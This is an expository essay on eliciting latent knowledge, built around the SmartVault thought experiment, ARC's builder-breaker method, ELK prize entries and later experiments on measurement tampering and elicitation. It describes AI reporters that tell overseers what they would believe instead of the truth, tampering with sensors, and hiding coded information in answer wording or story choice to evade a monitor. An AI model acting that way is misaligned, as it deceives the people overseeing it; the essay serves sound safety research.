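# Checking what one AI model says it knows with a second model and a channel people can read

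## The problem of learning what a model knows but does not say

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that people cannot check. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computation but omits or denies in its answers. The standard example, an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, comes from the technical report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on making AI systems behave as people intend, published the report.

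The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the defences, because there are too many and they interact in ways too complicated to follow. The owner therefore trains an AI to operate them. The core of that AI is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate the forecast videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose video would be rated highest.

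Suppose that one sequence of actions lets a robber put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and leave with the real one. The predictor correctly forecasts a video with a diamond in it, people like the video, and the system chooses those actions, though nobody built in a wish to deceive. The Astral Codex Ten essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) tells the story with a photo taped over the lens, and stresses that the thief has not outwitted the AI. The AI helps the thief because doing so earns a good rating, which is all that training favoured.

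Christiano and colleagues recommend using more cameras but don't want to depend on them, since a capable enough system might find a plan that fools all the sensors at once. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. They argue that the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not have forecast what the camera shows once it no longer shows the room. The question is simple, but it is hard to train something to answer it honestly.

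### Two reporters with the same training score

The reporter is the part of the system that answers questions about what the predictor knows. In the SmartVault it is a second "head", an extra output on the same neural network, so it can use everything the predictor has already worked out. People need questions with reliable answers to train the reporter, and they have none for the complicated plans.

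The baseline strategy therefore starts with a weak AI running the vault, one whose plans people can follow from start to finish, including its crude attempts at tampering. People answer questions about those scenes and train the reporter on their answers, hoping that its honesty will carry over to scenes they can't follow. This hope has some basis, because the predictor has already built up an understanding of the room, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put that understanding into human terms.

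A reporter that does this is called a direct translator. To define it precisely, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with probabilities attached and arrows showing which variables depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what occupies that point. The person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond by searching through the points, without needing the video, and then looks up which human description covers those coordinates.

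The alternative is the human simulator, which takes only the action sequence and the video from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and answers with that conclusion. Here is how both would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| Scene | Answer a person gives | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | No |
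| A robber clumsily tapes a photo over the lens, then takes the diamond | No | No | No |
| A robber puts up a flawless screen, by steps nobody can follow, and takes the diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the scene with the flawless screen. That is also the only scene people can't label correctly in the training data, because nobody knows that the obvious label is wrong.

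Let *h(x)* be the human answer for scene *x*, *T(x)* the direct translator's answer and *S(x)* the human simulator's. If the labellers make no mistakes, *T(x) = S(x) = h(x)* on every training scene. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. Both reporters have the same loss here, so nothing in the data favours *T*. If the labellers are fooled in even one training scene *x′*, then *h(x′) = S(x′) ≠ T(x′)*, and the human simulator has strictly the lower loss. Christiano and colleagues assume perfect labels, which makes their objection stronger because the baseline has no guarantee even then.

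### When a model "knows" that its answer is wrong

The objection to the human simulator is that it gives a wrong answer while the predictor knows better, so the objection depends on what "knows" means. Christiano and colleagues use a working test in which anyone who wants to count an answer as a failure has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows the answer is wrong.

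A model counts as understanding a question if it can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case that uses the same words. Its answer is unambiguously wrong only if the error concerns concrete things in a central case. For example, saying that the diamond is still there is unambiguously wrong if a thief has swapped it for a fake and run off with it, but not if the thief has replaced its atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years. The sign that a model knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event took place. An appendix adds the causal condition that some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact in question, and that the model's predictions should be good because of that feature.

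The authors "don't pretend to have a formal definition" of knowledge. They offer the criteria as strong evidence and leave the final decision to human judgment. They argue that the lack of a definition has done no harm so far, because every strategy they examined fails in cases that nobody would dispute. That seems fair for a thought experiment, whose inventor can stipulate what the predictor computes. Nobody can stipulate this for a real network, so the condition about causes becomes hard to check.

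Experimenters therefore use something they can measure instead. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests for facts that a language model "can't or won't state when asked", such as the native language of the person who wrote an English essay. The researchers put each question to the small open model Qwen3-8B in 32 different phrasings. They gave it either the text itself or only written descriptions of its activations, the lists of numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. For almost every phrasing, the model answered more accurately from the descriptions. So direct questions missed information that could be obtained another way. The result is weaker evidence that Qwen3-8B uses this information for anything, as the SmartVault's predictor must. Also, another trained model wrote the descriptions and may have done some of the inferring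 itself.

### Builder and breaker

The case against the baseline is one round of a game that ARC uses as its research method. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker responds with a test case that specifies how the predictor works internally and how people answer questions. The builder then says which reporter training should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad one that it could produce instead. The strategy fails unless the builder can show that the scenario contradicts itself or that training would find the good reporter after all.

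Later rounds give a better idea of how hard the human simulator is to get rid of. Suppose a trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and labels the scenes herself. When she hacks the camera through a flaw that the watchers didn't think of, a reporter that imitates the watchers gets the label wrong. The breaker then proposes a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, one who checks for every flaw that any human could think of. It matches all the operator's labels, and it still misses an attack that rests on physics no human understands. (ARC argues that AI assistance and debate between models push this boundary outward without removing it.)

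The builder can also penalise complexity instead of changing the data. This should favour a translator, which needs only a sort of dictionary, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor models individual atoms or uses concepts that people lack, translation can become more complicated than simulation, and the penalty then selects the human simulator. Such a difference between a model's concepts and people's is called an ontology mismatch. When ARC announced the report, it named the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

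A subtler approach penalizes reporters that rely on whatever the predictor computes last. A human simulator relies on the finished video, which the predictor computes after the facts about the diamond, so it should be penalized more than a reporter that uses those facts directly. The breaker responds with a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond later, but only if he can do it unseen. When he tampers with the camera, the theft is still undecided, but it is already certain that no person will ever believe he stole the diamond. A reporter under pressure to answer early can therefore use that certainty to answer "the diamond is safe" at that point.

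ARC wants a strategy that works no matter what training produces inside the network, so one coherent story of this kind is enough to defeat a strategy. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* points out that a counterexample therefore counts however improbable it is, but it must still be coherent. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes an AI that predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. He then notices that this is impossible because the computer would have to be part of its own simulation, so he has to rebuild the story around a less extreme model before it counts again.

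A counterexample shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but the method can't estimate how likely the strategy is to fail, so counterexamples shouldn't be read as forecasts. In the same essay, Christiano describes a failure much like the SmartVault's, in which hacked cameras show people a pleasing but false picture. He thinks this is pretty likely eventually, but "far from certain", and possibly a long way off. Christiano and colleagues also allow that the baseline may work well in practice.

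At the time, Christiano thought there was perhaps an even chance that a worst-case solution exists. ARC's next attempt, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, was to distinguish cases where a model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to stay. This work has made little progress. In the more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher, speaking personally, describes it as "mostly on the back burner" and admits to having no account of how it would work.

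### The baseline in experiments

Experiments can test whether real networks go wrong in this way. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the SmartVault into code. Each example is a short Python program in which the vault is a list that starts with a Diamond object in it, and a protector and a robber each act on the list. Three measurements stand in for the camera: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and altered code still reports the right shine and description, so all three measurements come out positive even though the diamond is gone.

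The researchers supplied trusted examples, in which the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted set in which a tenth of the cases were fakes like the one with the rock. The task was to tell real successes from fakes without seeing the true answers for the untrusted set. As before, "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" fit the trusted examples equally well. On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. A second dataset held stories about an AI that has a profit target and sometimes forges the evidence of its success. On these stories, small classifiers that read the model's activations and learned only from trusted stories ranked a forgery above a genuine success more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers built these fakes themselves, and no model learned to tamper, so the result concerns how training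 generalises, not how often tampering would arise.

Newer work on the same idea is also discouraging. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that learn from easy questions or without labels, using Llama language models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. When the data contained a feature more conspicuous than truth, most methods picked out that feature, even though the prompt plainly specified truth as the target. They tended to sort factual claims about politics by political leaning. They were also often as confident about contested political opinions as about arithmetic. No method did reliably well on all the challenges.

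None of these is strictly a human simulator, because the methods picked up a conspicuous feature of the data and not a model of what people believe. But the SmartVault example illustrates the same mechanism, in which several rules fit the available evidence and training settles on the wrong one. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, go further and call the gap between what models represent and what they report an empirical matter by now. They cite studies in which a network's internal signals predict whether its claim is true even when the text misleads. Those studies are good evidence that latent knowledge exists, but they don't show which reporter a given training method would produce.

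### A second model and a readable channel

The SmartVault's reporter is an extra output on the predictor's own network. Many later proposals and experiments add a second model that uses, questions, reads or tests the first model's reports. The two models communicate through a human-readable channel, meaning text that a person can also read. This setup is appealing because a person can't check whether the diamond is in the vault, but a second model can ask a thousand questions, compare the replies, or see whether it can complete a task using the information. One proposal rewards the first model when its answers are useful to the second.

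Many of these arrangements rely on reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the first model scores well whenever its text seems right to the second, training can produce the equivalent of a human simulator, with the second model in place of the human.

Some second models see only text, whether questions and answers, arguments, or the first model's written reasoning. They can learn about the first model only from what it writes. If that writing is always consistent with itself and with what an onlooker would believe, the second model has little evidence of anything the first model knows but does not say.

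Other second models also receive the first model's activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a natural language autoencoder, in which a verbalizer turns an activation into a written explanation and a reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation. The score improves as the reconstructed activation gets closer to the original. This method doesn't use the first model's own answers, so that model can't withhold information by leaving it out of them. But the verbalizer now does the reporter's job, which raises the same question of whether its text translates the activation or gives what a reader would expect to find there. ARC's reporter belongs in this group because it also reads the predictor's internal computation.

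Text-only methods can sometimes uncover what a model hides at least as well as methods that use its activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a second model, the auditor, that is instructed to investigate the first model and guess its secret. The auditor reads a transcript and, in some trials, the output of tools that examine the first model's internals. In trials with direct questions about the secret, those tools raised the auditor's success rate in two of the three settings. In the same two settings, a text-only method, writing the opening words of the first model's reply and letting it continue, uncovered the secret with a very high success rate.

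## Rewarding a model for answers that help a second model

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened its game of builder and breaker to the public as a prize contest. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a training strategy could win without solving ELK if it survived every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would have to assume something new about the world to defeat it. Entrants sent in 197 proposals, and ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000.

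The most popular winning idea in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s ELK contest was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task. Sixteen people and teams are listed under this idea, and the next largest group has six. One of the sixteen, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, had already won $10,000 in the first round. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* counts 30 proposals from 25 people in that round. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and ARC hadn't expected so many entrants to converge.

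### Why varied answers are not enough

The idea improves on a simpler one, which is to reward reporters whose answers either are hard to predict or change when the predictor's activations change. This could favor the direct translator because, when two scenes produce the same video but the diamond is safe in only one, it gives different answers for the two scenes while the human simulator gives the same answer for both.

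A reporter can earn this reward by answering at random. Suppose it is asked ten yes-or-no questions about things the camera doesn't show, such as whether anybody has copied the vault's keys. Suppose also that the true answer to each is "yes" in 5% of scenes, independently of the others, and that a person who has watched the video would give each "yes" the same 5% chance. A bad reporter can use the predictor's activations as a random seed, the starting number for a process whose output looks random. The process picks one of the worlds the person considers possible, choosing likelier worlds more often, and the reporter answers all ten questions as if that world were real.

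Its answers for two scenes with the same video agree on any one question with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and on all ten with probability 0.905¹⁰, or about 37%. At least one answer therefore differs in about 63% of such pairs. A truthful reporter's answers would differ equally often, but here the differences are unrelated to what happened in the vault.

This trick makes human simulation only slightly more complex and slower. Where the human simulator is simpler and faster than the direct translator, the random version is too, so a preference for simple or fast reporters doesn't rule it out. The judges had already listed this counterexample and gave the best proposals of this kind only an honourable mention.

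### The second model's task

Random answers vary, but nobody can do much with them. The winning entries therefore reward useful answers, and they measure usefulness by training a second model:

1. The predictor forecasts a video, and the reporter reads the predictor's activations and answers questions about the scene.
2. The second model receives those answers, but not the activations.
3. It uses the answers to perform a task. In the most common version, the task is to guess the predictor's activations.
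4. The better the second model does, the more reward the reporter gets, on top of its reward for matching people's answers in scenes they can judge.

In some versions the second model gets only a few answers. In others it can question the reporter freely until it has an essentially complete picture of the scene in human terms. The task varies as well. A few entrants had the second model predict future observations, or act in the physical world, for example by tampering with sensors or defending them. The Alignment Research Center put all of these in one group because they run into the same difficulty. (The natural language autoencoders of 2026 train a pair of models on a close relative of the activation-guessing task.)

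The hope is easiest to see with the flawless screen, where the video is the same as in a quiet scene but the predictor's activations differ. The answer "the diamond is gone" helps the second model predict which kind of activations to expect. The human simulator's answer, "the diamond is there", fits both scenes, so it doesn't help the second model tell them apart.

One way to write the reward uses *z* for the activations, *a* for the answers and *q* for the probability that the second model gives to the correct activations:

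reward = log₂ *q(z | a)* − log₂ *q(z)*

If the answers raise that probability from 1 in 1,000 to 8 in 1,000, the reward is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss, and each bit doubles the probability of the correct guess. The formula doesn't measure whether the answers are true. The method assumes, perhaps wrongly, that true statements about the scene will be the easiest way for the reporter to raise *q*.

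### Why the second model must have limits

Random answers fail this test only if the second model has limited computing power. The random-seed reporter computes its answers from the activations, so its answers rule out some patterns of activations. With unlimited time, a second model could work out the reporter's answers for every possible pattern and discard the patterns that don't fit. It would then learn as much from the scrambled answers as from true ones. A model without enough computing power for this search gets almost no help from the scrambled answers, but "the diamond is gone" still helps it.

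Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this distinction a mathematical form. Let *V* be the set of prediction methods that an observer can afford to use. *H_V(Y)* is the lowest average surprise that any of these methods achieves when predicting *Y* without help, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. *H_V(Y | X)* is the lowest average surprise when the observer also has *X*. The usable information is the difference between them:

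*I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)*

If *V* contains every possible method, this becomes mutual information, the standard measure from Claude Shannon's information theory. Mutual information can be misleading for observers with limited computation. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an opponent's intercepted, encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because an observer with infinite computation could decrypt them. For any other observer, the usable information is close to zero. Decrypting the messages raises it, even though in Shannon's theory processing a message can never add information.

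The contest entries fit this scheme, with the reporter's answers as *X* and the activations as *Y*. If the second model is as good as its limits allow, the average reward is the usable information in the answers. With an unlimited second model, scrambled facts would earn the same reward as plain ones, so the proposal is most plausible with a limited one.

But the limit can't be too tight either. If processing can create usable information, then a human simulator creates some when it turns a video into a verdict. A second model that receives the video but can't interpret it would benefit from that verdict, and would reward the human simulator for it. So the second model should understand the video about as well as a person does but still be unable to unscramble random answers. That leaves a range of suitable models, though nobody has shown how wide it is.

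Rewarding the reporter for answers that help a person instead of a second AI, for instance to predict the rest of the video, would favour the human simulator. Suppose the reporter honestly answers that the diamond is gone. A person who doesn't understand the tampering would wrongly expect the video to show an empty pedestal, when it shows a diamond. The human simulator takes the predicted video into account and answers that the diamond is there, so the person correctly expects to see one. People predict well from its answers because those answers describe a world that works the way people think it does. Human simulation does take more computation when it has to match future observations, but the Alignment Research Center replies that this leads back to the robber who tampers first and steals later.

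### A code in the answers

The breaker commonly assumes that a model has learned to do exactly what its training rewards. Here the training rewards answers that give the second model information about the activations. The model could do that with true answers, but it could also use steganography, which means putting information in a text beyond what an ordinary reader would understand from it.

A reporter can easily pass information to the second model through the wording of its answers. If it has eight ways to say that the diamond is in the vault, its choice among them can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and ten such answers can carry 30. The second model gets this information from the phrasing whether the answers are true or just what a person would believe, so the reward no longer gives the reporter a reason to translate honestly.

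The reporter can also use questions that people can't settle. These questions have no labels in the training data, so a wrong answer costs nothing. The ten questions above show how much there is to gain. A "no" is what anybody would expect and carries only 0.07 bits, while a "yes" is rare and carries 4.3. The average for a truthful answer is its entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable something is:

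−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits

Ten truthful answers therefore carry about 2.9 bits. In 60% of scenes, all ten are "no". A reporter that ignores the truth can use all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of "yes" and "no" equally often, and so send up to 10 bits. It could make the first answer depend on whether a certain activation is above its average, the second on another activation, and so on. The second model sees many pairs of answers and activations during training and can learn the convention from them. Learning it takes little computation, so limiting the second model's computation gives little protection.

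| How the reporter answers the ten questions | Bits the answers carry about the activations | Bits a limited second model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfully | 2.9 | Up to 2.9 |
| As a person would after the video ("no" each time) | 0 | 0 |
| At random, with the activations as the seed | 2.9 | Almost none |
| In a code that the second model has learned | 10 | Up to 10 |

The code loses its advantage in capacity only if the true answers are as unpredictable as possible, which for independent yes-or-no questions means that each is "yes" half the time. The answers to questions about rare disasters, which are the questions people most want answered, are much more predictable than that.

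The Alignment Research Center thinks channels like these are available in almost every situation. The breaker could use them without a substantial new assumption about the world, so proposals that a simple code could defeat got at most an honourable mention.

### Repairs

The stronger entries tried to close these channels. The simplest way to prevent a code in the wording is to allow only a small set of answers, such as "yes" and "no". If the answers have to be longer, another model can rewrite them before the second model sees them. The entry *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*, in which the AI has to write notes that are useful to itself, calls this rewriting model a Synonymizer. A Synonymizer takes a text, image or video and produces something with the same meaning in a different form. An ideal one would remove any code in the phrasing, but it would not change a false "yes", because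 "yes" is part of the meaning.

The same entry suggests training several systems separately and swapping messages among them. Systems that learned from human language should agree on what "the diamond is gone" means, but they have no reason to share a private code. A system reading another's note would therefore understand its ordinary meaning but not any coded one. According to the entry, systems that keep exchanging messages during training would eventually settle on a common code. The swaps slow this down, and the hope is that the systems will have put the most important information into plain language by then.

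An entropy penalty makes the reporter pay for unpredictable answers. This looks promising, since the coded answers above have 10 bits of entropy and the truthful ones have 2.9. Suppose the reporter earns one point for each bit that the second model learns and loses λ points for each bit of entropy. If its answers depend only on the activations and the second model can use all the information in them, those two quantities are equal, and the score is (1 − λ) times the entropy:

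- With λ = 0.5, the code scores 5 points and the truth 1.4.
- With λ = 2, the code scores −10 and the truth −2.9, but a reporter that always says "no" scores 0 and beats them both.

No value of λ makes the truth score highest. The penalty can work if true facts about the scene are worth more per bit than anything else the reporter could easily compute and send. If each truthful bit earned three points and each coded bit earned one, with λ = 0.5, the truth would score 7.2 and the code 5. True facts may be worth more in some cases, since whether a robbery is under way affects many of the predictor's activations at once. But this is an assumption about the predictor, and the penalty does nothing to make it true. The penalty also fails to catch a code in which only 5% of the answers are "yes", because such a code has the same entropy as the truth.

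Requiring the answers to be consistent with each other is a stronger repair. Suppose the questions are whether the diamond is in the vault, whether it is in the robber's pack and whether it is anywhere else. Three independent yes-or-no answers could carry 3 bits. But exactly one of these answers can be "yes", so only three of the eight patterns are possible, and the capacity falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. With thousands of connected questions, to send a particular message, a reporter has to find a set of answers that both contains the message and describes a possible world. The Alignment Research Center thought that constraints like this could make steganography require much more computation.

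### A code in the choice of story

To get around the consistency requirement, the breaker imagines a reporter that picks one of the worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the video and answers every question as if that world were real. Its answers are short, plain and consistent with each other. The reporter encodes the message in its choice of world.

Suppose the evidence leaves open whether a robber came in. A story about a robbery could involve any of four people, any of four entrances and any of 64 arrival times, which makes 4 × 4 × 64 = 1,024 stories. If all of them fit the video, the choice among them can carry 10 bits. The ten arbitrary answers could carry the same amount, but these stories contain no contradictions for anyone to find.

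In ARC's simplest example, the second model asks what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The reporter can say almost anything, because nothing else in the scene depends on what happens there. Trainers can fix this by avoiding questions unrelated to the task. The *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts* entry suggests training the model to give an uninformative reply to such questions, and claims only that this partly solves the problem.

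Tampering is harder to deal with. Once a person suspects that the camera was tampered with, they can learn very little from the video about what is really happening, and questions about the robber are plainly relevant. The reporter can then choose many details freely, including whether there was any tampering, so its answer to the question that ELK was meant to settle may become part of the code.

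*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that covers such cases. It compares two readers of a message, a receiver that knows the code and a sentinel that is about equally capable but doesn't know it. Classical definitions instead compare a suspicious message with a sample of messages known to be innocent, and nobody has such a sample for a language model. Building on the measure of usable information described above, the paper defines the steganographic gap as the receiver's benefit from the message minus the sentinel's. A positive gap means that the message has hidden content, however ordinary it looks.

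If the benefit is measured in bits of information about the activations, ten truthful answers together give the receiver and the sentinel 2.9 bits each, so the gap is zero. A 10-bit code that only the receiver can read has a gap of 10 bits. If the phrasing of the truthful answers also carries 30 bits that only the receiver can read, the receiver gets 32.9 bits and the sentinel still gets 2.9, so about nine-tenths of the usable information is hidden from the sentinel.

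If this were applied to the contest entries, a sentinel trained on the reporter's answers as well as the activations could learn the code and would no longer be a fair comparison. A zero gap also doesn't establish honesty. When the human simulator's answer falsely states in plain words that the diamond is safe, both readers get the same information, so there is no gap. The gap could reveal that a reporter had started using a code, but trainers would still need another way to rule out human simulation.

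### Why the entries still won prizes

The judges awarded prizes in this group even though they could describe a counterexample to every entry. Under the contest's rules, an entry wins if the breaker needs to assume something new. It's easy to define the set of worlds that fit a video, but the Alignment Research Center allows that there may be no tractable way to find one that also contains a chosen message. The counterexample works only if the breaker assumes that such a world can be found efficiently in some possible situation, which the judges counted as a substantial extra pessimistic assumption.

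So a prize didn't mean that the judges expected a strategy to work. They also warned against reading too much into their decisions, which involved many fuzzy judgement calls and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. The counterexample doesn't show that a real reporter would find such a code. That depends on how much computation it takes to lie consistently while also sending a message, which nobody has established.

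### Checking answers across scenes

Christiano and colleagues had already discussed how hard it is to lie consistently in the original ELK report, which treats consistency checks as a strategy in their own right. Their check compares a reporter's answers across many scenes. Suppose two scenes have nearly identical actions and videos, but the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering in that scene and denies it in the other, it may be describing only what a person could notice.

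Some of the signs are statistical. In a worked example, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems wrong. Some action sequences repeatedly access a particular location in memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera, so it predicts a 49% chance of tampering for these sequences. A person can see the memory accesses but doesn't know what they do, and still puts the chance at 1%.

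In these cases the predicted video shows a safe diamond about half the time, and the person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations. The human simulator therefore reports each about 25% of the time. It reports both less than 1% of the time, because either one is enough to explain the video. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a successful defence 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, which is the rate expected if they were independent. The strong negative correlation in the human simulator's answers comes from reasoning backwards from the video, so trainers could penalise it.

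A human simulator that considers each scene separately would fail this check. To pass, it would have to compute how its answers in one scene compare with its answers in others. If the trainers choose the scenes at random, it can't predict which others matter, and there are exponentially many possibilities. Telling the truth might then be the way to stay consistent that takes the least computation.

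Christiano and colleagues compare this with a result from complexity theory about provers, who try to convince a less powerful verifier that something is true. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two provers who can't communicate have to tell a consistent story without either knowing what the verifier has asked the other. In general, they can't do this with a false story, even if they have exponential time.

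The breaker responds with a reporter that plays the "look consistent game". It tries to pass whatever checks a person can apply, rather than give the most believable answer in each scene. Against the statistical check, it could start with the human simulator's answers and search for pairs of events, such as tampering and a safe diamond, whose correlation would expose it. It could then change its answers to push the correlation the other way while keeping them compatible with the video. After enough of these corrections, its penalty would fall below the human simulator's.

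This defeats the strategy only if a way of cheating exists. Christiano and colleagues suspect that one always does, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. People usually choose between two consistent stories on other grounds, such as which is simpler or which relies on models that have worked before.

Cheating also has to take less computation than direct translation. Most of the computation in the example depends only on the person's model of the world, so it doesn't increase as the predictor grows. The exception is finding where that model is wrong. To learn that the person is wrong about the memory accesses, the reporter would seem to need to run the full predictor on several scenes, which could cancel out the computation saved by cheating.

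The breaker avoids this much computation by supposing a model of intermediate size. If the person's model has size *N*, the intermediate one might have size 2*N* and the predictor 10¹² × *N*. Mistakes that the intermediate model finds in the person's model are probably real, and the reporter could consult it many times using a small fraction of the computation that direct translation needs. This scenario is coherent, so it counts under ARC's rules. But it requires a model that is barely larger than the person's and still corrects the mistakes that matter for the check, and there's no obvious reason to expect one in every case.

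Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight". They think it quite possible that some consistency check would give direct translation a large computational advantage, and the contest rules reflect this. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspected that better data alone wouldn't solve ELK and that a strategy would probably have to look inside the model. ARC thought the most plausible way for a strategy based only on behaviour to succeed was to make the training objective too hard to game, perhaps with consistency checks.

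Such a check might be useful even if complete honesty didn't earn the highest score. If direct translation saved enough computation, the best-scoring reporter would at least contain a direct translator and use it as a shortcut, even if the reporter sometimes gave a different answer. Christiano and colleagues think this might deal with the hardest part of the problem, finding any training objective that makes a model learn the translation at all.

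## Making a model pass its own reasoning through readable statements

One way to make a model learn the translation is to train it so that good forecasts depend on it. In the contest entries described so far, the predictor's forecast doesn't depend on the reporter's answers. Three other designs pass the predictor's own reasoning through readable text, so anything the text leaves out is also missing from the forecast.

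### Forecasting from answers alone

*ELK contest submission*, by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, splits the network in two. The first half receives the observations, infers what is happening and answers questions about it, so it acts as the reporter. The second half has to forecast the rest of the video using only the first half's answers to its questions, and has no access to the footage or the first half's activations. In symbols, the first half is a function *O → (Q → A)*, which turns observations into a way of answering questions, and the second half is a function *(Q → A) → forecast*.

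Both halves learn from errors in the forecast. The second half uses reinforcement learning, because choosing a question is a kind of action. The first half also trains on questions that people have answered, which is meant to keep its answers in ordinary language.

A human simulator does badly here when the footage hides something that the first half can infer. Suppose a robber has put a screen in front of the camera and the glue under one corner is failing. The footage so far looks normal, but the first half can infer from the actions that the screen will soon fall. A direct translator reports this when asked, so the second half predicts a falling screen and an empty pedestal. A human simulator answers as a person who had watched the footage would, so it reports no screen and a safe diamond. If the screen falls in 50% of the scenes that look like this, the human simulator's answers don't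 help the second half predict which ones. Its loss is then one bit per scene higher than it would be with the direct translator's answers.

The argument needs training scenes like this, where forecasting well requires an understanding that people don't have. Nobody has to label them, because the later footage shows whether the forecast was right. The flawless screen isn't such a scene, because its video shows a diamond to the end and an honest answer about the diamond doesn't improve the forecast. The design therefore relies on honesty carrying over from scenes where the footage eventually reveals tampering to scenes where it never does.

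The second half can also avoid the problem by asking what the input was. A human simulator can answer that correctly, since a person who has seen the footage can describe it. The second half can then recover the footage from the answers and do all the difficult reasoning itself, after the readable answers instead of before them. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar would penalise long or unpredictable answers, as well as questions and answers that another network can tell apart from human ones. These penalties should discourage a frame-by-frame description. They agree that an entropy penalty stops only simple hidden codes.

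### Notes between the steps of a forecast

Hoagy Cunningham, who won a prize in the same group, makes the model write many times during a forecast. Cunningham's system is modelled on MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero plans with rollouts, which are sequences of imagined steps, and at each step it updates an internal state that represents the game. At intervals during a rollout, Cunningham's system has to write its internal state as a note. The Synonymizer described earlier rewords the note, and the system rebuilds its state from the new wording before it continues. If the note doesn't mention the loose screen, the later steps have to proceed without that information.

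At first the notes needn't mean what a person would take them to mean, since any set of symbols that survives rewording would work. Cunningham therefore adds human text to the training data, for example by attaching a description of later frames to a video. A system that reads the description correctly can predict those frames better, so training encourages it to learn the ordinary meaning of the words. It could still write its own notes in some other way. Cunningham thinks the proposal is weak on how to make the system use human language accurately, and considers hidden content its biggest flaw.

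### A penalty on notes that only one model would write

Cunningham's later proposal keeps the idea of training models separately so that they don't share a code, but uses a penalty in place of swapped messages. There are two models, and when model 1 writes a note *m*, it pays the loss

*L(m) = −(ln p̂₁(m) + ln p₂(m))*

Here *p̂₁(m)* is the probability that a saved, earlier copy of model 1 would have written the same note about the same scene, and *p₂(m)* is the probability that model 2 would have written it. Each term measures how improbable the note is under one of the models, so the total penalty is low only if both give the note a high probability.

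The two terms do different jobs, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose each model often adds a phrase that carries a message in its own code:

| Note | *p̂₁* | *p₂* | Loss from *p̂₁* alone | Loss from *p₂* alone | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The diamond is gone" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.41 |
| The same, with model 1's coded phrase | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 4.61 | 4.98 |
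| The same, with model 2's coded phrase | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 | 0.37 | 4.98 |

Model 1 would keep its own code if the loss had only the first term, and would copy model 2's code if it had only the second. When the loss includes both terms, the plain sentence has the lowest loss, and Cunningham's extra penalty on length increases its advantage.

But this works only while both models write the plain sentence reasonably often. If each wrote it less than about 9% of the time, and each gave the other's coded phrase a 1% chance, the coded notes would have the lower loss (before any penalty on length). So the penalty has to start before the codes replace the plain sentence.

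Unlike an entropy penalty, this penalty is small for a rare fact such as a robbery if both models have seen the evidence for it, because both would then mention it.

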